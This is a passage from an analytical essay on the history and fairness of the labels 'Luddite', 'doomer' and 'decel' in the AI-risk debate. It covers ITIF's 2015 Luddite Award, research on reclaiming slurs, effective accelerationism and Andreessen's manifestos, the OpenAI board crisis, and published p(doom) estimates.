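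Joy's own argument was mainly that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might reproduce themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building these technologies might also require only knowledge, without the rare materials and large programme needed for a nuclear weapon. He concluded that researchers should give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced on" the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's thesis was about something else. Years later, Woudhuysen's *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* still described the essay as "complete with a friendly reference to the Unabomber", even though the passage calls him criminally insane. The computer designer Danny Hillis had given Joy a better answer over dinner when he said that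 the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was discussing people merging with robots, and he may be right about that, but a self-copying organism might not give people time to adjust.

Joy also rejected the label. After describing the software and microprocessors he had helped create, he wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." His career showed that he liked computers, but had little bearing on whether he was right to want some research stopped.

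### The nominees for 2015

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for policies that speed up innovation, gave its first annual Luddite Awards for 2014. The winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had acted to stop the electric-car company Tesla from selling directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015). A year later ITIF nominated Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

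ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December and opened an online vote. The first was "Alarmists, even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The others were:

- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky
- Vermont and other states that limited automatic licence plate readers
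- Europe, China and others that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing
- the US paper industry, which opposed electronic labelling
- California's governor, who vetoed radio tags in driving licences
- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, which fought genetically modified food
- Ohio and other states that banned red light cameras

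These nominees had little in common. The paper industry presumably wanted to sell paper, while someone who objects to licence plate readers may be worried about the police rather than cameras. ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies" (Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*), which covers most of them. But ITIF also wrote that neo-Luddites want "a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change", which probably describes none of the ten. This is an example of what Stevenson called persuasive definition.

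ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the AI alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. The citation described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who stirred fear and hysteria". In the same statement, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, asked whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. ITIF therefore gave the award to people it did not consider Luddites, on the grounds that they might encourage others who were, which is a mild form of guilt by association.

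### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark had already answered the nomination in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines. If those two, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

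This shows that the label was too broad, but not that Turing was right. The argument is also limited because a pioneer can still want to hold back a particular technology, as Joy did. Their better point was that the accused had supported research on keeping AI beneficial and opposed offensive autonomous weapons, in open letters signed by thousands of AI researchers. The first letter did not ask anyone to slow AI down, and the research agenda in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, opens with AI's potential benefits. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell compared the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out the need to control a fission reaction.

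The comparison was fair in 2015 but became less so in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. After that, a critic could have accurately applied ITIF's definition to the institute, but would still have had to explain why a pause was a bad idea.

Perelman made a more general objection in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* (ACM Ubiquity, 2016). He compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire mocked supposedly wasteful government spending from 1975 to 1988. Those awards often went to publicly funded research, and critics thought the fear of ridicule discouraged scientists from taking risks. Perelman accepted that some alarms are bogus, such as those about vaccination, but said the honest response is to point out the errors. He did not entirely follow this advice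 when he remarked that, as far as he knew, Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science.

### How ITIF's reasons look in 2026

Two of the reasons ITIF gave were forecasts. Atkinson wrote that fully autonomous systems were "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)", that this "should not be debatable", and that worrying was therefore premature. Eleven years later, AI systems carry out long software and research projects with little supervision. The literal forecast is still open, since no machine has taken over the world, but a century now looks much too long, and Atkinson was plainly wrong to treat the date as beyond debate.

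Whether it was too early to worry depended on how long the preparations would take, as well as on when advanced AI would arrive. Russell's 2019 example is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to respond. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research, and there is a 10% chance of such AI arriving within 20 years. Waiting even a year then carries at least a 10% risk of finishing too late.

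Atkinson's other forecast was that the "negative campaign" could "potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI. Russell and Tegmark replied that the field had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had intensified. They cited the $1 billion that Musk and others had just committed to a new organisation, OpenAI. Investment has since grown enormously, though we can't know whether it would have grown faster without the warnings. The warnings may even have attracted some of the investment, because concern about AI's dangers was one reason for founding OpenAI, whose ChatGPT later set off an investment boom.

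In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Russell said he believed that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove him. If Russell is right, even alarm among the people in charge has not slowed development, which is close to the opposite of what Atkinson feared.

Atkinson's argument about benefits has held up better. He said that faster AI development would raise productivity and wages and create jobs, and that frightening people would delay these gains. Delays do have downsides. Russell answered that there will be no benefits unless someone deals with the risks, and gave nuclear power as an example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. But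 this example can also support Atkinson, because if the public overreacted to those accidents, excessive fear deprived the world of a useful source of energy.

Atkinson argued that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers' lives, and might spare civilians' lives too if programmers could restrict them to attacking known enemy combatants. Gizmodo doubted that machines could tell combatants from civilians, and added that the enemy would build such weapons too. Tests could help settle whether machines can make that distinction. Russell and Tegmark compared a ban on autonomous weapons with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which had not stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing.

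The rest of ITIF's case was weaker. Atkinson attributed the fear to 200 years of popular "paranoia about evil machines" and listed recent films with robot villains. This is Bulverism again, because it explains the fear without refuting it. Atkinson also mocked the idea of Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, "becoming self-aware". Hawking had instead warned about a very competent machine whose goals differ from ours, as City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award* explained. Such a machine could be dangerous without being self-aware.

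In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gave Russell a $25,000 prize for his work on AI safety. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) traces the problem he studied to Turing and Wiener, among others. The prize suggests that AI researchers had come to regard AI safety as a respectable part of their field, though it is no better than a mock prize as evidence about future machines.

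### Luddites again in the 2020s

After the release of ChatGPT, more writers used the word "Luddite" approvingly. An essay in Fortune (2023) suggested that "perhaps we all need to channel the spirit of Ned Ludd". In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, Skidelsky (2024) proposed bringing neo-Luddism into public debate because regulating AI would not be enough. His neo-Luddite would ask why countries that already produce plenty for everyone still try to maximise economic growth.

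The journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, retold the movement's history in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He told NPR in June 2026 that real Luddites are "anti-technology being used to exploit people". He says a Luddite asks how a technology will affect society and working life, and whether those effects are a better reason to adopt it than someone's profit. His position is much milder than Glendinning's programme, and closer to that of the Nottingham knitters than to that of the croppers, who wanted to get rid of the shearing frames.

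NPR also found a growing number of Luddite clubs on college campuses. Their members grew up with smartphones and now avoid them, often because they worry about what social media does to mental health. In New York that June, anonymous activists ran "The Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. The same month, the state moved closer to a law pausing the construction of new data centres. By then, graduating students had been booing speakers who praised AI.

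These people mean different things by "Luddite". A student who gives up her phone is making a choice about her own life, the knitters were bargaining with their employers, and Merchant is concerned with who controls a technology at work. Someone could easily agree with one of them and not the others, so a person who adopts the name still has to explain what she wants.

### Whether adopting an insult weakens it

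Psychologists call it reappropriation when people adopt an insulting label that is used against them. Galinsky, Wang, Whitson and colleagues studied it in ten experiments, published in 2013 as *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. In some of the experiments, people were more willing to use a derogatory name for their own group when the group had power, but having power as individuals did not make them more willing.

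In other experiments, people who had labelled themselves felt more powerful, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. People also rated the word less negatively afterwards, and a statistical analysis linked this change to the increase in perceived power. The effects appeared with insults such as "queer" and "bitch", but not with descriptive words such as "woman" or names for a majority group such as "straight".

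In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt describes the result as a feedback loop in which a group needs some power to claim the word and gains more by claiming it. She also notes that the effect has not appeared when people think the contempt in a word is justified, as with "Nazi", or when they see the group as too weak. The first limit may matter a good deal for "Luddite" because, unlike most of the words in these experiments, it insults people for an opinion rather than for what they are. People who think the opinion foolish will probably think the contempt is justified.

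Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It* reports that, across later experiments, observers rated a slur less negatively when its target reclaimed it, but also rated that person as less likable and less worthy of a job or promotion. In one experiment, participants believed they were chatting online with another participant, Minji, who mentioned a blog whose title either reclaimed or rejected a slur. An activist might accept those lower ratings more readily than a pharmacist who has to work with the same board next year.

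The type of label also affects how offensive people find it. In *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024) had 276 people read about a woman or man who used a descriptive label ("lesbian" or "gay"), a reclaimed one ("queer") or a derogatory one. Participants found the descriptive labels less offensive. Someone who mainly wants to avoid giving offence might do better with a plain description, if a short enough one exists.

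Popa-Wyatt distinguishes three stages of reappropriation. First, individuals use the word for themselves, then a group rallies around it, and finally outsiders accept the new meaning. "Luddite" has reached the second stage, with its congress and clubs. It has not reached the third, since the investor David Friedberg could still use it as an insult in 2026 and expect his listeners to understand.

Some critics of technology therefore think it is a mistake to adopt the name. If the pharmacist tells the board, "Yes, I'm a Luddite, and here is the trial log," members who know the word only as an insult will think she is admitting that she opposes all machines. Merchant has a whole book in which to correct that impression, but she has only a few minutes with the board. People who accept the name "doomer" take a similar risk.

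In her manifesto, Glendinning told readers that neo-Luddites were "not anti-technology" and then asked them to dismantle computers, so an opponent could quote the manifesto as proof that the insult was accurate. By 2015 ITIF was using "neo-Luddite", the name she had chosen for her movement, as an accusation against people who had never joined it.

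## 2005 to 2024: how doomer and decel entered the AI debate

The first people widely known as doomers were worried about oil. By the time the word entered the AI debate, in about 2022, it had come to suggest despair, though few of the people whom opponents now call doomers are despairing. The newer word "decel" spread from one online movement, whose members wanted AI built as fast as possible and used the word to insult people who wanted to slow AI down.

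### Doomers and oil

"Peak oil" is the moment when world oil production begins to fall. In the early 2000s some people thought it was at most a few years away and would ruin the economy. On 23 February 2005 a member of a peak-oil forum sorted the other members by what they expected. An "optimist" expected no effects, a "moderate" expected serious effects that people would survive, and a "doomer" thought it was all over for the human race. Few people had used the word "doomer" before then.

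Peak Oil Debunked's *CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006) retraces the reasoning behind the prediction. Its writer had read a website arguing that every alternative to oil would be too little, too late. The high-yielding farming that had proved Ehrlich wrong about India depended on fossil fuels, so without them, the reasoning went, billions of people would starve or die in wars over what was left. The writer fell into "a black despair", but was only "sort-of" a doomer because they were unwilling to surrender to fate. There were at least two kinds of doomer. Fatalists thought nothing could be done, while "powerdowners" wanted people to learn to live on less energy.

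Some doomers were happy with the name. Between 2006 and 2008 the website Resilience listed articles including "A doomer's garden" and one by a self-acknowledged doomer who thought it more important to discuss why people prepare for a crash than why they believe in one. Others objected to the label. In March 2005 one forum member argued that another was not a doomer, because someone who thought all effort futile would not have written a book and hundreds of posts. The same objection applies to most people later called AI doomers.

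In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay written in 2006, Hemenway (2010) admitted that many peak-oil people "chafe at the label" but thought a lot of them had earned it. When he suggested that the peak might bring "merely" unemployment and hardship, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naïve optimist and a "cornucopian", their own dismissive name for someone who expects plenty.

Hemenway first attributed their gloom to personality, then to a myth of suffering, death and rebirth that runs through Western culture. He listed many earlier prophets, among them William Miller, whose followers expected Judgement Day in October 1844. This is close to what Lewis called Bulverism, except that Hemenway did not treat the explanation as a refutation. "The apocalypts may be right this time," he wrote, adding that people drawn to such beliefs often have good reason to think they are in danger.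 An essay from the Social Science Research Council has since placed "AI doomers" in the same history of belief in the end of the world.

The peak oil doomers were wrong about the timing, at least. The world produced more oil in 2024 than in 2006, partly because American companies had learned to extract it from shale. Predicting this required studying drilling and prices, because the record of past prophecies held no information about shale.

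### From oil to AI

In 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began sharing a cartoon "doomer", a tired young man in a black woolly hat with a cigarette in his mouth. MEL Magazine describes him as one of several types, along with the "gloomer", "zoomer" and "bloomer", that 4chan users modelled on "boomer", the internet's mocking name for out-of-touch older people. The cartoon doomer was lonely, expected nothing good and had stopped trying, but he made no particular forecast, so the word now described a mood as much as a belief.

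People also used "doomer" for those who thought it was too late to prevent climate catastrophe, and the main complaint about them was fatalism. The climate scientist Michael Mann said in 2021 that "doomism" had arguably become a bigger obstacle to action than denial, since people who think the battle is lost have little reason to fight it. That complaint is fair when someone really has given up. Fatalism had been one meaning of "doomer" since the oil forums, but by this time it was probably the first one many people thought of.

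People who worried about AI often compared their estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Their own use of "doom" also made "doomer" an easy label for opponents to adopt.

But most of them were not fatalists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies refused. In May executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". People don't usually ask a government to prevent something they consider inevitable, so most of them were not doomers by the oil forum's definition, though they varied a good deal in how hopeful they were.

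### Where "decel" came from

In May 2022 someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter. Its supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and had long supported AI safety research. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI hardware company.

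The founders based their early case on physics and biology. In July 2022 they published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which cites Fisher's theorem from evolutionary theory. The theorem holds that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. The founders applied this to companies and technologies.

Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing by 10% a year, and half from firms shrinking by 10%. Average growth is zero. A year later the growing firms produce 55% of the output, so average growth has risen to 1%. If the rates were 50% instead, the growing firms would produce 75% of the output after a year, and average growth would be 25%. Making the spread five times as wide makes the improvement twenty-five times as large. On this view, a regulator who makes firms behave alike also slows their improvement.

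The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that whatever grows fastest will spread, not that its growth is good for people. The argument also assumes that the failures disappear and everyone else carries on. That is true when a company goes bankrupt, but if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. One reader attacked the founders' talk of following the "will of the universe" by comparing it to a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer and instead explains how her body will return nitrogen to the soil.

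The *Notes* called the other side "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) Within eight months the founders were using shorter labels. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript dated 3 March, records their conversation with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. Verdon spoke of a "decel psyop", meaning a propaganda campaign, and of talented friends who had become "doomerpilled". Another speaker said, "The problem is the decels." Nobody seems to have recorded who coined "decel". Verdon introduced it with "we call it", so the group had presumably been using it for some time.

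Verdon gave a humane reason for starting the movement. He said that clever friends had become depressed from reading about AI catastrophe, that he had heard of some who killed themselves, and that he wanted to spread something more hopeful. He also repeated the argument about variance, and conceded that more variance brings "more potential for downside". Other parts of the conversation were Bulverism. One speaker said that people who want central control of AI lack discipline in their own lives and "want a daddy in control". Andreessen compared them to communist professors who imagine they will be in charge after the revolution.

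"Decel" is a natural shortening of "decelerationist", but it also sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate". Public Seminar (2024) calls incels an online community of "radical misogynists". It describes how their slang, in words such as "gymmaxxing" and "proteinpilled", became ordinary among young people who spend a lot of time online, though most people who use it are not incels.

At least some speakers were borrowing the ending "-cel" from "incel", though the resemblance in "decel" itself could be an accident. Verdon also said "doomercel" in the March conversation, and by December people were using "safetycel" for someone who puts safety first. Neither of those words is short for anything. The ending implies that a person who wants AI to go more slowly is also lonely and resentful, which nobody had tried to show.

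People who used the word "decel" meant more by it than a view on AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of e/acc, describes decels as people who are passive and overly cautious about the future, typically employees of big technology companies who would rather be promoted than build something new. It also reports that e/acc's founders supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. One founder, known as Bayeslord, called this work valuable "reliability engineering" but added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The founders therefore partly agreed with the people they insulted, and disagreed with them mainly about how fast to develop AI and whether governments should have a say.

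The musician Grimes warned the founders in March 2023 that their tone was counterproductive. "You are freaking people out," she told them, adding that they were causing people at non-profits to press for regulation.

Supporters put "e/acc" in their Twitter names, and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, found at least seven variants of the label by that December. The design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot thought part of its appeal was the chance to say "we have a common enemy". A software founder with no settled opinion about extinction could join the movement, and take on its opponents, by adding the label to a profile.

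### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen brought this vocabulary to a much larger audience. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published that June, he wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", not a robot that will "decide to murder the human race". The next day Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, used the word "doomers" in a Fortune headline.

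In the essay, Andreessen sorted people who wanted AI regulated into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". During Prohibition, sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. He argued that sincere believers in AI risk were likewise helping companies that wanted rules to protect them from competitors. Anyone can check this for a particular bill by asking whether a small company could afford to comply. If it couldn't, that is a reason to change the bill, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

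Andreessen also said that some experts were "paid to be doomers", a phrase that the technology newsletter Disconnect picked out in a hostile review. Some people do earn a salary by studying AI risk, but that is no reason to dismiss their warnings, just as a city would not ignore a report of a cracked girder because the bridge inspector was paid. Similarly, Andreessen's firm stood to profit from AI, but that does not refute his claim that people control it. Critics of that claim needed to explain how people might lose control, as Russell and others had tried to do.

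On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words. In a section headed "The Enemy", he wrote that the enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "the limits of growth". Six decades earlier was 1963, the year after Carson's *Silent Spring* was published, and the last phrase is nearly the title of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about World3. The list grouped Carson's successors, company safety departments and people afraid of extinction into one campaign, much as *Chemical Week* had once grouped opponents of pesticides into one "motley lot". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* also quotes a passage about the "continuous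 howling from Communists and Luddites".

The Manifesto's most serious argument against caution is that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which Andreessen called "a form of murder". He may well be right that people would die. Suppose AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, and that a one-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 8 million lives on average and lose 5 million. If it lowered the chance by only 0.05 points, it would save 4 million and do more harm than good. So the case for a delay depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI, if at all.

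Calling a delay "murder" doesn't change this sum. It is the noncentral fallacy again, because people condemn a typical murderer for meaning to kill, while someone who asks for a delay means to save lives, even if she is mistaken. People who want a delay could just as easily call Andreessen a murderer for hurrying.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list of enemies. Fortune (2023) judged that both essays were "largely concerned with bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents". The critic at 404 Media expected to hear the word "decel" in reply, and professed a fondness for hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch. Joy had defended himself in much the same way in 2000. The critic made a better point in arguing that being for or against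 "technology" decides very little, because the same technology can serve very different ends, as nuclear power and nuclear bombs do.

### Noah Smith's case against decels

Economics blogger Noah Smith used the label in a title that same month, but he defined it and gave reasons. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel* first describes the word as derogatory slang for someone who wants to slow technological progress. Smith adds that most decels "probably wouldn't explicitly think of themselves this way", but that their attitudes work in that direction. This makes the definition much wider, because it can include people who don't want to slow anything down.

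His best example was opposition to Covid vaccines. The inventors of the mRNA method had won a Nobel Prize that week, and he cited statistics from several countries showing that the vaccines had saved lives. He listed criticisms he considered legitimate, including objections to compulsory vaccination and to the early claims of near-perfect protection, and applied the label only to people who spread falsehoods. His second example was solar power. Opponents said that only subsidies kept it going, and he replied that poor countries, which can hardly afford subsidies, were adopting it rapidly. In both cases a reader could check the evidence and might reasonably conclude that the opponents were wrong.

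Smith offered much less on his third example, AI. He mentioned "a few online 'rationalists'" who were "screaming" about Skynet and said the main public fear was about jobs, but he answered neither worry. The figures on vaccines and solar panels concern technologies that people had already tested. They might support a general presumption in favour of new technology, but they provide no evidence about whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves.

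One reader, who agreed with Smith about most other technologies, correctly objected that the warnings came from many computer scientists and engineers, and linked to the extinction statement. Another said that during the pandemic people had treated even Smith's "legitimate" criticisms as anti-vaccine, and that this refusal to discuss them had made the public more suspicious. If so, the anti-vaccine label, though fair to people who spread falsehoods, did some harm when it was also applied to more careful critics.

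Smith attributed the hostility to a decade of social unrest and to resentment of people with higher status. He had already argued that opponents of vaccines and solar power were mistaken, so he followed Lewis's rule in those two cases, but not on AI. He concluded that technology is "a force to be harnessed, not fought", though many signers of the pause letter would say they were trying to harness it.

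### The week OpenAI fired its chief executive

"Doomer" and "decel" were both in use when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on 17 November 2023. President Biden had signed an order on AI at the end of October, and a week later TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* reported that prominent researchers had begun to push back against the doomers' influence. It said that the doomers might be sincere but that others were exploiting them.

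The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but many observers took the dispute for a battle between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down. On 20 November, with Altman still out, TechCrunch wrote that one group in the AI debate was "sometimes called the 'decels'". It gave the signers of the pause letter as an example and, in a much milder description than Verdon's, said they were still in favour of building AI and just wanted to be more careful.

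The label did fit one person, Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive. He had said that September that he favoured slowing AI development. But a law firm later reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. If the review was right, anyone who relied on the labels to explain the dispute misunderstood it.

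Altman returned within a week, but people went on describing the industry as two camps. At the end of December, *Business Insider* reported that e/acc had Silicon Valley "split" over how to regulate AI (quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*). In February, Adams and Hoffman (2024) introduced Verdon as a man who thinks AI doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction (*Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*).

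*O.K., DOOMER* (Marantz, 2024), a long New Yorker article on the subject, took its title from "OK boomer", a phrase that young people use to dismiss an older person without arguing. The article was less dismissive than its title. It opens in the Berkeley apartment of the researcher Katja Grace, where people worried about AI met for dinner. Many readers who shared their concerns thought the article was fair.

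On 29 July 2024 Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a decel as someone who believes that new technologies are developing so quickly that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow progress down. The entry quoted the TechCrunch article and didn't mark the word as an insult. Someone could accept this description and still dislike the word, because the definition doesn't record the tone in which people say it. The definition is also narrower than Smith's, since it requires a decel to want the slowdown. The accelerationists' critics later applied the word to the movement's political allies, as in 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. From 2025 officials and company heads used both "doomer" and "decel".

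### The quarrel over saying "doomer"

Some people who used "doomer" were themselves worried about AI. In 2023, a contributor to a forum popular with AI safety researchers asked such people to stop using the word.

The contributor's main argument was about identity. "Given the evidence I have, I think AI will probably kill us" is a belief, and new evidence can change it. "She is a doomer" sounds more like a lasting fact about a person. If she and her friends have accepted the label, she may find it harder to lower her estimate, because she would also be leaving a group. The contributor quoted an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. This is plausible, but the contributor had no measurements to support it. One commenter blamed social media for the hostility between camps and expected changing a single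 word to make almost no difference.

The word was also ambiguous. The contributor had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but found at a party that other people defined it differently. A researcher who puts the chance at 15% and campaigns for a pause is a doomer if the word means anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about, but not if it means someone who expects catastrophe. An opponent can call her a doomer in the first sense and then argue against her as if she expected catastrophe.

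Several people defended the word, or at least its use. Some said that colleagues in Berkeley used it without malice, as shorthand for a real cluster of opinions. The most forceful defender argued that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme would be given some name. According to this writer, its members used to call themselves the "AI safety community", until Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of them, campaigned to replace the phrase because he thought less serious concerns had taken it over. Outsiders then had to choose between a name that members rejected and one that they found rude. The writer chose the rude one, but would switch if members agreed on a better name.

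The writer was right that people need a short name, but exaggerated the lack of one. Yudkowsky's campaign did not bind anyone else, and the organisation behind the extinction statement was called the Center for AI Safety. But "AI safety" also covers many people who expect things to turn out well, so it did not suit someone who wanted to refer only to the pessimists.

Another commenter thought that critics of the AI-risk argument would answer, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When asked whether anyone had done that, the commenter remembered a widely shared post but couldn't find it. "Denier" is at least as dismissive as "doomer", because it suggests that the evidence is as settled as it is for the Holocaust or global warming.

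The forum discussions produced a number of other names, none of which replaced "doomer".

| Proposed name | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Yudkowsky's preferred term; clear, but awkward to say, and few people took it up |
| AI pessimist | Also describes people who expect AI to do harm but think talk of extinction is nonsense |
| AI concerned | Covers almost anyone with a worry about AI, and is hard to use as a noun |
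| AI prepper | A prepper stores food to survive a disaster, which is no use against extinction |
| Risk mitigator | Could equally be someone who sells insurance |

The label "AI pessimist" would mislead people more than "doomer" does, because it puts critics such as Timnit Gebru in the same group as Yudkowsky. Gebru, an AI researcher, thinks the industry is doing serious damage now, but she is scathing about predictions of doom. When e/acc appeared, she called its supporters "absolutely bonkers".

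"AI optimist" has the same fault. One commenter thought AI could kill everyone but was confident that governments would agree on a treaty to prevent it, and so could claim to be an optimist. The few people who expect AI to replace humanity and look forward to it could also claim the name.

The contributor who started the argument preferred to say what a person believes rather than use a name at all, as in "people who think there is at least an 80% chance of catastrophe". The length might even be an advantage, because it would discourage people from talking about each other instead of the evidence. For a shorter term, "AI risk sceptic", which some writers now use for the other side, is a better model than most of the names in the table, because it specifies the claim a person doubts and a sceptic can accept it without embarrassment.

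## Whether the people called doomers form one camp

The people called doomers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and it is hard to find one who thinks that nobody can prevent it. Journalists still often describe the AI debate as a contest between two sides. Fortune (2025) wrote of "the doomers versus the optimists" and of an Nvidia camp and an Anthropic camp. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. This picture is partly accurate, because people who agree on one question about AI risk tend to agree on others.

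### Three opinions under one word

People use "doomer" for at least three opinions. The mildest is that AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and that this is reason enough to act. A stronger one is that extinction is likely. The bleakest, the one climate doomers were usually criticized for, is that nobody can prevent disaster. How likely a disaster is and how preventable it is are separate questions, so someone could think extinction 70% likely but easy to prevent, or 5% likely and impossible to prevent.

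Thinking a catastrophe is plausible also differs from thinking it is likely. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one face has a star, and three others might have one. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one. You might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up, since as many as four faces could have one. The real chance is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on how many of the three uncertain faces have stars. A person who worries about AI mainly because so much is unknown is considering possibilities like those three faces, and can want precautions without expecting the worst.

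In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, and other researchers gave numerical estimates of the risk. The table combines some of these with other well-known estimates, as reported in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
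|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "doom", not further defined |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | about 20% | human "annihilation" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, with no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
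| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined |

The numbers alone aren't enough to rank these seven people by pessimism. A 10% chance within ten years may be a gloomier forecast than a 20% chance with no time limit. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%, and the figures don't show whether he changed his mind or meant something different.

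The mildest opinion is common among people who run AI companies, including Amodei and Musk, who are in the table. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as Amodei did. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. If this opinion is enough to make someone a doomer, the word can't also mean an opponent of AI.

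In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This is a strong warning, but it doesn't imply that he thinks the catastrophe will probably happen.

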